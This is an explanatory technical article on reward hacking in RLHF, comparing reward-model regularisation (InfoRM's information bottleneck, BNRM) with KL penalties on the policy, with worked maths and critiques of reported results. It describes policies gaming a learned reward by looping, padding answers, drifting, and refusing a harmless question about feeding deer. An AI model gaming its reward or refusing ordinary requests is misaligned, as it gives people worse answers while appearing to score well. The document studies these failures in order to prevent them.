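# Regularising the reward model and the policy together in reinforcement learning from human feedback

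## Reward hacking and the two places to constrain training

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give responses that people prefer. People compare pairs of responses, a second neural network called the reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model then trains to score highly with the reward model. Because the score is only an estimate of what people want, training can lead the language model to responses that score well but that hardly anyone would choose. Researchers call this reward hacking or reward overoptimisation. Engineers can guard against it by constraining the training of the reward model, the language model, or both. It is less clear how much constraining the language model still helps once the reward model is constrained.

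### The three stages of RLHF

*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) includes the outputs of several trained models on a set of test prompts. One of these prompts, "How can I set food out for wild deer to eat?", can serve as an example for following the whole procedure.

The first step, supervised fine-tuning, uses example responses to train a model that has only learned to continue text. The resulting SFT model answers questions in the style of the examples. On the deer prompt, it gave four tips: choose suitable food such as apples, carrots or corn, put it somewhere safe for deer and people, keep it stocked, and check the local rules.

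Reward modelling comes next. Suppose the SFT model produces two responses to the deer prompt, one with the four tips and one that says only to scatter some corn on the lawn, and a labeller prefers the tips. The reward model is a network, usually a copy of the SFT model with a new final layer, that reads a prompt and a response and returns one number, r. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons, turns two such numbers into a probability:

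P(chosen preferred to rejected) = σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

If the tips score 2.0 and the corn answer 0.5, the difference is 1.5 and the predicted probability of the labeller's choice is about 0.82. Training adjusts the network to make the observed choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the average over all labelled pairs of

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

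Here the loss is about 0.20. If the two scores were swapped, it would be about 1.70. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding a constant to every score doesn't change it. It also depends only on responses in the labelled pairs. For any other kind of response, the score is whatever the network extrapolates.

In the last stage, reinforcement learning (RL), the labellers have no further part. The policy, which is the language model now under training, starts as a copy of the SFT model and writes its own responses, which the reward model scores. In its plain form the objective is

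maximise over π: E[r(x, y)], with prompts x from a prompt set and responses y from π(· | x),

where π(· | x) is the policy's probability distribution over responses to x. Nothing in this expression keeps the policy near the SFT model.

Most RLHF work optimises the objective with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which samples responses and estimates the advantage of each token, meaning how much better the outcome was than the average outcome from that point. It then makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. PPO also keeps each update close to a recent version of the policy. This slows the policy's movement but doesn't limit how far it can end up from the SFT model. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) traces the development from PPO to later algorithms such as GRPO, which drops the separate network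 that PPO uses to estimate average outcomes. The objective stays the same across these algorithms.

### What reward hacking looks like

When Miao's team trained a policy against an ordinary reward model with no penalty, the policy refused to answer the deer question. Its response contained an apology, an appeal to its ethical principles, and a recommendation to seek help for substance use and mental health problems, then repeated the words "by reaching out for help and support" in a loop. This behaviour probably came from the preference data. The reward model had trained on a collection of helpful dialogues and a collection of harmless ones, and in the harmless collection the better response is often a refusal that expresses concern. A reward model that gives high scores to the wording of a refusal, whatever the question, would fit many of those comparisons well.

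Reward hacking occurs when the learned reward rises but true quality stays flat or falls. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) defines overoptimisation more narrowly, as the regime in which a higher learned reward strictly lowers the true reward. This definition excludes the plateau that often comes before the fall.

Detecting this requires a measure of true quality, and human judgement of every intermediate policy is expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore used a large, fixed reward model in place of human labellers, with its score serving as the gold reward. The gold model labels the comparisons, a smaller reward model trains on those labels, and the policy trains against the smaller model. The experimenter can measure both scores at any time. Typically, both rise at first,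 then the learned reward keeps rising while the gold reward levels off and falls. Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, the conference paper that preceded the 2025 work, found the same pattern with a 7-billion-parameter gold model and a 1.4-billion-parameter policy, and the fall was worse when they deliberately flipped a quarter of the labels.

Gao and colleagues point out a limitation of their simulation. Human labellers sometimes choose a response that only appears to meet their intent, and a policy can learn to exploit that too. Experiments of this design cannot detect the problem because they define the gold model's scores as the truth.

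Outside simulations there is no gold reward to consult. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, advises testing the policy by some independent measure and never only with the reward model it trained on. Miao and colleagues used GPT-4 for this, partly to compare responses and partly to label individual responses as hacked or not. Their labelling prompt names three signs:

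- Repetition: the response says the same thing over and over in similar sentences.
- Over-caution: the response refuses a harmless question out of concern about safety.
- Drift: the response departs at length from what the user asked.

The deer answer is both repetitive and overly cautious. In an example of drift, the answer starts with a sound explanation of soil for cacti, wishes the reader luck with their gardening, and then explains how to move a succulent outdoors.

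These symptoms match the underlying definition only loosely. A fluent, confident falsehood shows none of them, even if the reward model scores it highly. The SFT model, meanwhile, can show them without any reinforcement learning. In the same set of printed examples, its answer to a question about keeping a chinchilla gives most of its text twice, which fits the description of repetition. Counts of hacked responses based on this prompt are therefore best read as counts of a few familiar kinds of bad answer.

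### Spurious features and shifted responses

Reward hacking arises partly while the reward model trains. Many reward functions fit the same set of comparisons, and the model can learn one that relies on features that accompanied preference in the training data but are not what people prefer. This is called reward misgeneralisation. Length is the standard example. If informative answers tend to be long, a reward model can predict the labels fairly well by measuring length, and a policy trained against it will pad its answers.

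The other part arises during RL, as the policy moves towards responses unlike the ones that labellers compared. Length is again an example. If longer responses really were better within the labelled data, the reward model extrapolates that trend. The policy follows it past any length in the data, and at some point the extra text stops helping. Gao and colleagues use this example, and they had seen such very long answers in other experiments.

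A small piece of mathematics in their paper shows why the distinction matters. Let the learned reward equal the true reward plus independent noise, with both normally distributed. Among responses with a given learned reward, the average true reward then rises with the learned reward at the rate

Var(true) / (Var(true) + Var(noise)).

If quality and noise have equal variances, a response that scores two points above average is on average one point better. Noise of this sort makes the learned reward overestimate quality, but more optimisation still improves quality, so the noise cannot make the gold curve turn down. Gao and colleagues expect a feature such as length to behave much like noise when it correlates with quality only through a common cause. They attribute the downturn mainly to responses outside the reward model's training distribution. This is their interpretation of the curves,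 as they did not isolate the two effects experimentally.

Other work supports the idea that reward models become less accurate as responses shift away from those they were trained on. LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, measured accuracy on unfamiliar prompts and unfamiliar responses and found that reward models were more sensitive to unfamiliar responses. This is a problem for RL because it changes the policy's responses. *MetaRM* (2024) tracks the spread of score differences between responses to the same prompt and reports that it shrinks as RL proceeds, so the reward model becomes less able to tell the policy's better responses from its worse ones.

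The two causes also make each other worse. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes overoptimisation as covariate shift under model misspecification. If a reward model cannot represent human preference exactly, training fits it to the best compromise for its training responses, which come from the SFT model. That compromise is no longer the best one once the policy produces different responses. Unlimited comparisons of SFT responses would not fix this. The shift would do far less damage if the reward model could represent preference exactly and the comparisons covered the relevant responses.

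One remedy is to keep collecting comparisons on the policy's current responses and retrain the reward model on them. According to Gao and colleagues' analysis, this helps but leaves the noise component unchanged. It also requires new labels each time. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that when the reward model and the policy learn together, the policy determines the reward model's training data, and errors can accumulate once the policy no longer produces varied alternatives. The methods that follow mostly take the labelled data as given and add constraints.

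### Why a constraint on one side leaves a gap

The RL objective is an average of rewards over the policy's responses, so it can be changed through either the reward a response receives or the probability that the policy produces it. Shen and colleagues use this distinction to classify the whole field of policy optimisation, and they describe failures that changing only one of the two leaves partly unsolved. Much of their material concerns reasoning and tool use, so it serves here more as a framework than as evidence.

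Even a better reward model makes errors, and optimising a policy against it without a constraint selects for responses that it overrates. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 candidate answers to the deer question are equally good and that the reward model's errors on them are independent and normal with a standard deviation of one point. The top-scoring answer is then overrated by about 2.5 points on average. With 10,000 candidates, the average is about 3.9. Halving the errors halves both figures, but the overestimate still grows with the number of candidates. It does real harm when bad answers receive large favourable errors, as seems to have happened with the refusals. Miao and colleagues report something similar for InfoRM, their improved reward model. Without a constraint on the policy, response quality still declined late in training on the harmlessness prompts.

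The usual way to constrain the policy while keeping an ordinary reward model is a KL penalty, which penalises the policy for moving its token probabilities away from those of the SFT model. This does stop the policy from refusing the deer question, but its answer gives the same four tips as the SFT model's, with two of them in a different order. The policy from the team's own method recommended particular feeds, compared types of feeder and explained how to keep one clean. The team picked these examples, so they illustrate the mechanism but are weak evidence of how often it occurs. The mechanism is plausible, though, because distance from the SFT model is a poor guide to whether a change is good, and penalising distance discourages useful additions as well as hacks. A small distance doesn't guarantee safety either. Gao and colleagues note that a tiny, well-aimed change to a policy could alter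 its behaviour substantially.

Either constraint alone would suffice in an extreme case. With a perfect reward model, the policy would need no penalty, and a policy that could not move from the SFT model could not hack the reward, though it could not improve either. The argument for using both applies to the many cases in between, where the reward model is decent and it is worth letting the policy move some distance from the SFT model.

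Aouad and colleagues give a version of this with numbers in it. In their simplified model the true rewards of possible responses are independent normal variables with standard deviation s, the reward model's information comes from M comparisons, and the policy may diverge from its starting point by at most K. Any given response has a probability p of being a suitable answer to the prompt. The achievable gain in true reward is then at most

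s · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The smaller of the two terms determines the bound. With 100,000 comparisons and p = 0.01, the data term is about 7.6, so raising the divergence budget beyond 7.6 cannot raise the bound. Ten times as many comparisons lifts the data term to about 9.9 and the bound by about 14 per cent, provided the budget grows too. A law of this form closely fitted simulations with a 70-billion-parameter gold model. The theorem concerns the amount of preference data. Regularising a reward model adds no comparisons, so the theorem does not show that better use of the same data would have the same effect.

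### Three designs

Designs that constrain only the reward model change how it is trained, then optimise the policy against its score without constraint. Examples include averaging several reward models, correcting for length, and the information bottleneck, which removes from the reward model's internal representation information that does not help predict preference. Designs that constrain only the policy keep the ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model and subtract a penalty from its score during RL, most often the KL penalty.

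One way to combine the two is to put a KL penalty on top of a regularised reward model. The constraints then have separate sources, so a flaw in the reward model does not weaken the penalty. Alternatively, the regularised reward model can supply the penalty as well. Miao and colleagues do this with IBL, which penalises the policy for responses that lie far from the SFT responses in InfoRM's latent space, the space of short vectors from which InfoRM computes its scores. The advantage is that this penalty responds to differences relevant to preference and not to mere changes of wording. But if the bottleneck has discarded the feature that marks a hack, neither the score nor the penalty will reflect it.

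To measure what the policy constraint contributes, one must train with and without the penalty while keeping the reward model fixed. Miao and colleagues did this for InfoRM, which they ran alone, with KL and with IBL, and for the ordinary reward model, which they ran alone and with KL. They did not pair the ordinary reward model with a latent penalty, arguing that outliers in its latent space do not reliably correspond to hacked responses. The benefit of IBL is therefore known only when it is added to InfoRM.

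## Training the reward model through an information bottleneck

An ordinary reward model computes its score from the language model's last hidden state, a vector of several thousand numbers (4,096 in Llama2-7B). Besides the quality of the response, that vector encodes features such as its length, layout and stock phrases, and the Bradley–Terry loss does not penalise the reward model for using them. An information bottleneck passes each response through a small, noisy vector before scoring it and adds a penalty to the loss for the information in that vector. Training then favours keeping a detail only if it improves the prediction of people's choices by enough to outweigh the added penalty.

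### Mutual information and the bottleneck objective

The mutual information between two random quantities A and B is the average amount by which learning one reduces uncertainty about the other:

I(A;B) = H(B) − H(B|A).

Here H(B) = −Σ p(b) log p(b) is the entropy of B, a measure of uncertainty, and H(B|A) is the average entropy left once A is known. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. A preference label on a pair of responses has entropy log 2, about 0.69 nats, if either response is equally likely to win. If the longer response wins 60 per cent of the time, knowing which one is longer leaves 0.67 nats of uncertainty, so length carries about 0.02 nats of information about preference.

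Naftali Tishby, Fernando Pereira and William Bialek introduced the information bottleneck in 2000. Given an input X and a label Y, they look for a representation S of the input that is informative about the label but otherwise compact. In the form now common in deep learning, the objective is

maximise I(S;Y) − β I(X;S).

The strength β sets how much information about the label each nat of information about the input must bring to be worth keeping. At β = 0.1, the minimum is a tenth of a nat. Since S depends on the label only through the input, I(S;Y) can never exceed I(X;S), so an empty representation is best when β is 1 or more.

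Nobody can compute these quantities directly for text, because they involve the distribution of all possible responses. In 2016 Alexander Alemi and colleagues replaced each with a bound that a neural network can estimate from samples, which made the bottleneck trainable by gradient descent. Miao and colleagues adapted this variational form to preference data, and they know of no earlier use of it in RLHF.

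### From the objective to a trainable loss

InfoRM starts from a slightly different objective:

maximise I(S;Y) − β I(X;S|Y).

X is now a prompt with a pair of responses, S is the pair's latent representation, and Y is the label recording which response the person chose. The second term measures how much information S contains about X beyond what Y already provides.

Because S depends only on X, I(X;S) = I(S;Y) + I(X;S|Y). The conditional term I(X;S|Y) is therefore never larger than I(X;S), and replacing it with I(X;S) gives a lower bound on the objective. This only makes the bottleneck a little tighter, because the original objective is proportional to I(S;Y) − (β / (1 + β)) I(X;S). With β = 0.1, the replacement raises the relative weight on I(X;S) from 0.091 to 0.1.

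**Bounding the useful information from below.** I(S;Y) depends on the true probability of the label given the latent representation, which is unknown. A second network, the decoder, supplies an estimate q(y|s). No estimate can have a higher average log-probability than the truth, so

I(S;Y) ≥ H(Y) + E[log q(y|s)].

The data fix H(Y), and training can ignore it. The remaining term is the usual log-likelihood of the labels.

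**Bounding the total information from above.** I(X;S) equals the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of p(s|x), the distribution of latent vectors for one input, from p(s), their distribution over all inputs. The KL divergence of one distribution from another is the average logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. As p(s) is unknown too, a fixed prior ψ(s) takes its place, which can only raise the average:

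I(X;S) ≤ E[KL(p(s|x) ‖ ψ(s))].

Miao and colleagues use a standard normal prior, in which the coordinates are independent and each has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The divergence from this prior applies to the latent vectors during reward model training and is separate from the KL penalty on the policy.

**Choosing a Gaussian encoder.** For each response, the encoder outputs a mean m and a spread τ for every latent coordinate. The divergence from the prior then has a closed form:

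KL = ½ Σ (m² + τ² − 1 − log τ²), summed over the coordinates.

Training has to sample a latent vector s, but gradients cannot pass through a random draw. The usual solution, called reparameterisation, is to draw standard normal noise ε separately and compute s = m + τε. Because only ε is random, the gradients with respect to the mean m and standard deviation τ can be computed by ordinary calculus. Miao and colleagues use one draw per response.

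**Inserting the Bradley–Terry term.** If g(s) is the score that the decoder assigns to a latent vector, the estimate q is the Bradley–Terry probability from the two scores. The loss for one pair becomes

loss = −log σ(g(s_chosen) − g(s_rejected)) + β (KL_chosen + KL_rejected).

### The network, with a worked example

The changes to the reward model are small. Its final layer outputs a mean and a spread for each of 128 or 256 latent coordinates. The decoder is a small multilayer perceptron that turns the latent vector into a single number. Miao and colleagues train for one epoch to limit overfitting.

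Suppose the latent space has only two coordinates, and the encoder gives the four-tip answer to the deer question a mean of (1.2, −0.3) and a spread of (0.5, 1.0). The first coordinate contributes ½(1.44 + 0.25 − 1 + 1.39) ≈ 1.04 nats and the second ½(0.09 + 1 − 1 − 0) ≈ 0.05. The total is about 1.08 nats, which adds about 0.11 to the loss at β = 0.1. The first coordinate contributes most of the penalty because its mean is far from zero and its spread is narrow, so it identifies the response fairly precisely. The decoder can learn little from the second, because its noise has a standard deviation of 1 and its mean is only 0.3 from zero.

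Keeping information about a response lowers the total loss only if it improves predictions by more than the penalty it adds. In the earlier example, scores of 2.0 for the tips and 0.5 for the corn answer gave a Bradley–Terry loss of 0.20, against 0.69 for a reward model that scores both answers the same. If the penalty for the corn answer is also 0.11, the pair's total penalty is about 0.22, which is less than the 0.49 reduction in the Bradley–Terry loss. If a third coordinate records whether a response mentions apples, with a mean of 1 or −1 and a spread of 1, it adds a penalty of half a nat per response. If apples don't help to predict what people choose, the total loss falls when training moves both means back to zero, and the reward model stops distinguishing responses that mention apples from those that don't.

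When β is too small, the encoder can give all responses narrow spreads and widely separated means, so the model is close to an ordinary reward model with an extra layer. When β is too large, every response gets a mean near 0 and a spread near 1, the decoder receives only noise, and the Bradley–Terry loss stays at 0.69. Miao and colleagues chose β = 0.1 after tuning.

Setting β to 0.1 makes the bottleneck tight. Suppose a reward model predicts 74 per cent of choices correctly, roughly what the paper's models achieve on held-out pairs, and its predicted probabilities match the observed frequencies. It can then lower the average Bradley–Terry loss by at most 0.33 nats. At the optimum the penalty cannot exceed this reduction, so the two responses' combined KL divergence from the prior can average at most about 3.3 nats per pair. That total is spread over at least 256 coordinates, so most of them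 must lie close to the prior most of the time. In practice β probably determines the width of the bottleneck much more than the nominal number of dimensions does.

### Which features a bottleneck removes

The bottleneck filters out information that doesn't help predict the labels in the training data, because those labels are the only measure of human preference in the loss. A spurious feature such as length does help predict them, so the bottleneck can keep it, even though Miao and colleagues describe the bottleneck as a filter for information irrelevant to human preference.

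There is still a reason to expect some improvement. If people choose longer answers only because they tend to be more informative, and the latent vector already records how informative an answer is, then encoding length as well uses more information without improving the prediction. A reward model without a bottleneck could keep both. But this argument depends on the reward model being able to recognise informativeness. Length takes few nats to encode, so if the network recognises informativeness poorly, the bottleneck may favour length instead. The theory doesn't determine which of these happens, so experiments are needed to find out.

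### Simulation and accuracy results

The first experiments, from 2024, used small models. Miao and colleagues trained reward models of 70 million, 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters on comparisons labelled by their gold model, with all prompts taken from AlpacaFarm, a set of instructions meant for this kind of simulation. With the 1.4-billion-parameter InfoRM, the late fall in gold reward did not occur, with or without the flipped labels, and both rewards kept rising. Larger versions of InfoRM did better, and switching to InfoRM raised the final gold reward more than enlarging an ordinary reward model did. When the RL prompts came from Flan, a different collection of tasks, the gold reward stayed fairly stable under InfoRM, while the ordinary reward model's results got much worse.

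In the same simulation, a KL penalty helped the ordinary reward model up to a coefficient λ of 0.001 and hurt it at larger values. InfoRM finished ahead at every value tested.

The flipped labels test only whether the reward model resists random errors. A random flip has no connection with the text, so a network can fit it only by encoding something specific to that pair, which the bottleneck penalises. A bias towards long answers, by contrast, is systematic and recurs across thousands of pairs. Resistance to random flips is therefore weak evidence of resistance to length bias.

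In the 2025 work, Miao and colleagues measured the reward model's accuracy directly, as the share of pairs in which it scores the better response higher. They trained an ordinary reward model and an InfoRM from each of four language models, using Anthropic's helpful and harmless comparisons. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with the ordinary reward model first and InfoRM second. Only the last two columns use test data from the same source as the training data.

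| Base model | RewardBench | RM-Bench | TruthfulQA | HelpSteer | Helpful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 64.9 → 68.7 | 62.1 → 63.3 | 40.6 → 46.9 | 57.6 → 60.2 | 73.6 → 73.7 | 72.3 → 72.7 |
| Llama3-8B | 68.9 → 71.2 | 61.1 → 61.5 | 44.0 → 45.3 | 59.8 → 62.7 | 73.4 → 73.6 | 70.3 → 72.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 70.0 → 72.1 | 61.8 → 62.2 | 47.9 → 50.4 | 60.3 → 61.1 | 73.7 → 73.6 | 73.6 → 73.4 |
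| Qwen2.5-7B | 77.3 → 78.5 | 65.6 → 66.2 | 53.9 → 54.5 | 59.7 → 62.3 | 74.7 → 74.4 | 73.6 → 73.2 |

On familiar data the two reward models score nearly the same, except that InfoRM gains 2.4 points with Llama3-8B on the harmless pairs. On unfamiliar data InfoRM scores higher in all sixteen comparisons, as one would expect if the bottleneck discards features that were redundant on the training distribution and misleading elsewhere. The gains are modest, though, and the table does not report variation across training runs. The gains on RewardBench also shrink as the base model improves, from 3.8 points for Llama2-7B to 1.2 for Qwen2.5-7B, so it is unclear how much would remain with a much stronger model.

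Of the four unfamiliar benchmarks, RM-Bench has the smallest average gain from InfoRM, about 0.7 points. RM-Bench is designed to test whether style can sway reward models, so we would expect the largest gain there if InfoRM helped mainly by removing stylistic shortcuts.

Miao and colleagues tracked the average length of responses on AlpacaFarm and the helpful prompts while training Llama2-7B policies with RL. The policy trained against InfoRM wrote much shorter answers than the one trained against the ordinary reward model, which they take as a sign that the bottleneck removed length bias. Another explanation is that the policy trained against the ordinary reward model had begun to hack its reward through repetition, as in the looping answer to the deer question. Repetition would lengthen its answers even if the reward model did not favour length itself. A cleaner test would hold a set of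 responses fixed and measure how strongly the scores rise with length.

### The generalisation bound

InfoRM also comes with a theorem. It concerns generalisation error, the average amount by which the loss on new data exceeds the loss on the training data. With n training examples, Miao and colleagues state that this error is at most

a^(L/2) · √((2c²/n) · log I(X;S)),

where L is the number of layers that lose information, a is a constant below 1, and c reflects how widely the loss varies. Less information in the latent representation means a lower bound, which would justify the bottleneck. For the proof they refer to a 2022 paper by Zhang, Zhang and Tao on odometry, the estimation of movement from sensor data.

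The formula as printed cannot hold in general, because when I(X;S) is below 1 nat its logarithm is negative and the bound is the square root of a negative number. Bounds of this kind normally have the mutual information itself under the root, so the logarithm may be a mistake. They also normally use the information that the learned weights contain about the training set, which measures how much the network has memorised. I(X;S) is the information that a latent vector contains about its input, and limiting it doesn't automatically limit memorisation. A second, looser version of the theorem replaces I(X;S) with the number of possible latent vectors, which is infinite for a continuous Gaussian latent space.

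Even a corrected formula would not apply to RL, so the case for InfoRM has to rest on the experiments. Both losses in the theorem are averages over the distribution of labelled comparisons, and RL moves the policy's responses away from that distribution. A reward model could have no generalisation error on pairs of SFT responses and still overrate a looping refusal that never occurred among them. Miao and colleagues cite the bound as consistent with InfoRM's accuracy on unfamiliar benchmarks, but it applies only to data like the helpful and harmless pairs, where InfoRM and the ordinary reward model are almost equally accurate.

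### Sparse factors in place of a compact vector

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, Duan, Rong and colleagues (ICML 2026) object that a bottleneck leaves relevance implicit and often fails to separate meaning from nuisance features. Their Bayesian Non-negative Reward Model (BNRM) computes the reward as a sum over 1,024 factors. Each factor contributes its activation for the response multiplied by a weight shared across all responses. Both are non-negative, so no factor can lower the reward.

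Suppose there are three factors. The better response has activations (2, 0, 1), the worse one has (1, 0, 3), and the shared weights are (0.8, 0.5, 0). The scores are 1.6 and 0.8, so the better response ranks higher. With equal weights of 1, the scores would be 3 and 4, and the worse response would rank higher because of the third factor. The zero weight removes that factor from every score. Duan and colleagues call this correction error rectification and report it in 25.5 per cent of their test pairs. In another 64.9 per cent, the right response already ranked higher on activations alone, and the weights widened the margin.

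Training resembles InfoRM's. The network outputs the parameters of distributions over the activations and weights, and the loss adds a divergence from a prior to the Bradley–Terry term. The prior is a gamma distribution, which allows only positive values, and the network samples from a Weibull distribution because it is easy to reparameterise. The aim is sparsity, meaning that only a few factors are active in any one response and only some of them have an appreciable weight.

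It is unclear whether the prior produces the benefit. The best strength for the divergence term was only 10⁻⁵, and with a tenth of that BNRM still scored 72.7 per cent on RewardBench, against 72.5 at the preferred setting and 64.5 for the ordinary reward model. Most of the benefit may come from the restriction to non-negative values and the activation function, which can set factors to exactly zero.

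Duan and colleagues' comparison includes InfoRM and so provides a useful outside check on it. They trained two versions of Google's two-billion-parameter Gemma model on 40,000 or 400,000 comparisons from the Unified-Feedback collection. The table shows accuracy in per cent on held-out comparisons from the same collection and on RewardBench.

| Base model and training pairs | Held-out: ordinary | Held-out: InfoRM | Held-out: BNRM | RewardBench: ordinary | RewardBench: InfoRM | RewardBench: BNRM |
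|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, 40,000 | 68.8 | 71.6 | 74.2 | 64.5 | 71.2 | 72.5 |
| Gemma 2B, 400,000 | 72.1 | 76.2 | 77.0 | 68.2 | 72.7 | 73.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 40,000 | 74.5 | 73.9 | 77.2 | 75.7 | 79.2 | 79.7 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 400,000 | 76.6 | 77.3 | 78.8 | 77.5 | 80.7 | 79.5 |

InfoRM scores 3.2 to 6.7 points higher than the ordinary reward model on RewardBench. These results come from a team with a competing method, which has no incentive to overstate InfoRM's performance, so they are better evidence of the bottleneck's effect on unfamiliar data than Miao and colleagues' own table. BNRM outperforms InfoRM in fourteen of sixteen comparisons across RewardBench, HHH Alignment and MT-Bench, but its average lead on RewardBench is only about 0.3 points.

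They also ran a cleaner test of length bias on RM-Bench's hard pairs, where the worse response is deliberately longer and better formatted. The correlation between length and score was 0.49 for the ordinary reward model and 0.12 for BNRM, and they report that BNRM also has less length bias than InfoRM. However, accuracy on those pairs was only slightly higher. The ordinary reward model chose the better response 33.6 per cent of the time and BNRM about 36 per cent, where guessing would give 50. Formatting may partly explain why BNRM still preferred the worse response in most cases.

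BNRM is attractive partly because people can inspect its factors. Duan and colleagues had GPT-5 describe what the responses that activate a factor have in common, and found factors for safety refusals, step-by-step guides and shallow one-line answers, among others. They write that seven such families recur across random seeds, base models and datasets, but in their own listing three of the seven are missing from at least one rerun, and in one run a single factor appears under three families. The labels are probably a helpful guide to what the reward model responds to, but a factor does not always represent a single concept.

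The results after RL are harder to interpret. Duan and colleagues trained two eight-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO against several reward models and tested them on eight benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and instruction-following. For the policies trained from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they report averages of 75.0 for BNRM and 62.8 for InfoRM, but the eight InfoRM scores in the same table average 67.4. Most of the remaining gap comes from TriviaQA, where the BNRM policy scored 72.0 and the InfoRM policy 30.6, and from the reading test RACE. Without these two benchmarks, the averages are 74.1 and 73.9. For the second Llama model, the reported averages are 62.3 and 55.3, but the individual scores average 62.3 and 62.0, and the model scored 62.1 before any RL. Preference training is unlikely to have taught a model that many trivia answers, so the TriviaQA gap may come largely from how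 the policies format their replies.

Those benchmarks measure ability more than reward hacking. In a more relevant blind test, two people with doctorates compared 50 pairs of answers to difficult user requests. They preferred the BNRM-trained policy in 51 per cent of their judgements and the original Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in 31 per cent, with the rest tied. That suggests the training improved the answers, though 50 pairs is a small sample. The test didn't include a policy trained against InfoRM, so it can't show which of the two reward models is harder to hack.

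## Constraining the policy alone

The best policy under a KL penalty has an exact formula. It shows how large a reward error the penalty can offset and how much improvement the penalty prevents.

### The KL penalty and its exact solution

With the penalty, the RL objective becomes

maximise over π: E[r(x, y)] − λ KL(π(· | x) ‖ π_SFT(· | x)).

The divergence is an average over the policy's own responses, and λ converts it into points of reward. At λ = 0.5, a response that is ten times as likely under the policy as under the SFT model loses 0.5 × log 10, or about 1.15 points.

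PPO assigns rewards to tokens, so implementations split the penalty up. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, and each token's reward therefore includes the term

−λ log(π(token | prompt, earlier tokens) / π_SFT(token | prompt, earlier tokens)).

The reward model's score usually arrives at the last token, but the KL penalty applies at every token. If the policy has raised a token's probability from 0.2 to 0.6, sampling that token lowers the reward by 1.1λ. If the policy has halved a token's probability, sampling it raises the reward by 0.69λ. On average the penalty never adds to the reward, because a KL divergence cannot be negative.

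The policy that maximises the objective is

π*(y | x) = π_SFT(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / λ) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the sum of the numerator over all responses. This follows from rewriting the objective as λ log Z(x) − λ KL(π ‖ π*). The first term doesn't depend on the policy, and the second reaches its maximum of zero when π equals π*. Nobody can compute Z(x) for text, so PPO approaches π* by sampling and may stop well short of it.

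The formula can also be solved for the reward that any policy implies, which is λ log(π / π_SFT) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. This term cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) puts the implied reward into the Bradley–Terry loss and trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

### How much reward error the penalty can absorb

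Suppose the SFT model produces a hacked response with probability 0.001, the reward model overrates it by 5 points, and every other response scores 0. At λ = 0.5, the exponential factor is e¹⁰, about 22,000, and the hack takes about 96 per cent of the optimal policy's probability. The policy's average reward is about 4.8 points, and its penalty is about 3.2 points. The table shows two ways to prevent this. The last column gives how much the probability of a response that is truly better by 1 point grows under each, relative to responses that score 0.

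| Overestimate of the hack | λ | Hack's share of the policy | Boost to a truly better response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 96% | 7.4-fold |
| 2 | 0.5 | 5% | 7.4-fold |
| 5 | 1.25 | 5% | 2.2-fold |

The hack's share depends only on the ratio of the error to λ, so cutting the error to 2 and raising λ to 1.25 suppress it equally well. But the larger λ also suppresses the good response. A better reward model therefore allows a weaker policy constraint, which leaves more room for real improvement. That assumes the better reward model has a smaller error on the hack, which higher average accuracy doesn't guarantee.

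The hack's share rises abruptly, passing one half once the overestimate exceeds roughly λ log(1/p), where p is the hack's probability under the SFT model. With p = 0.001 and λ = 0.5, this threshold is about 3.5 points. For a one-in-a-million response it is 6.9 points, so making a hack a thousand times rarer only doubles the threshold.

### What the penalty did to gold reward

Gao and colleagues made the first systematic measurements of this trade-off in 2022. Their gold model had 6 billion parameters, and they trained learned reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of its comparisons. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy in two ways: with PPO, and with best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses from an unchanged policy and keeps the one with the highest learned reward. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, they found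 that the gold reward, measured from its starting level, followed

- d(a − b·d) for best-of-n sampling, and
- d(a − b·log d) for RL.

The constant a describes the early gain and b describes the losses that grow with distance. Each method has its own values for both. The team chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats of divergence, and it then accurately predicted the results up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats.

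In the RL formula, gold reward peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and falls back to its starting level at e times that distance. Larger reward models had a smaller b and nearly the same a, so gold reward peaked higher and at a greater distance. A 6-billion-parameter policy peaked at almost the same divergence as the smaller one.

All of these RL runs had λ = 0. When Gao and colleagues varied λ, the penalty raised the learned reward at a given divergence but left the gold reward there unchanged. A penalised policy followed the same gold curve but settled earlier along it, so they compare the penalty to early stopping. These results suggest that a KL penalty can keep a policy from passing the peak in gold reward but can't raise that peak. Gao and colleagues caution that the finding may be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters.

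*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extended the curve to DPO and its relatives by fitting the RL formula with GPT-4 win rates in place of gold reward. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic in the divergence. So dropping the separate reward model does not remove overoptimisation. Correcting for length did not remove it either, and may have made it worse.

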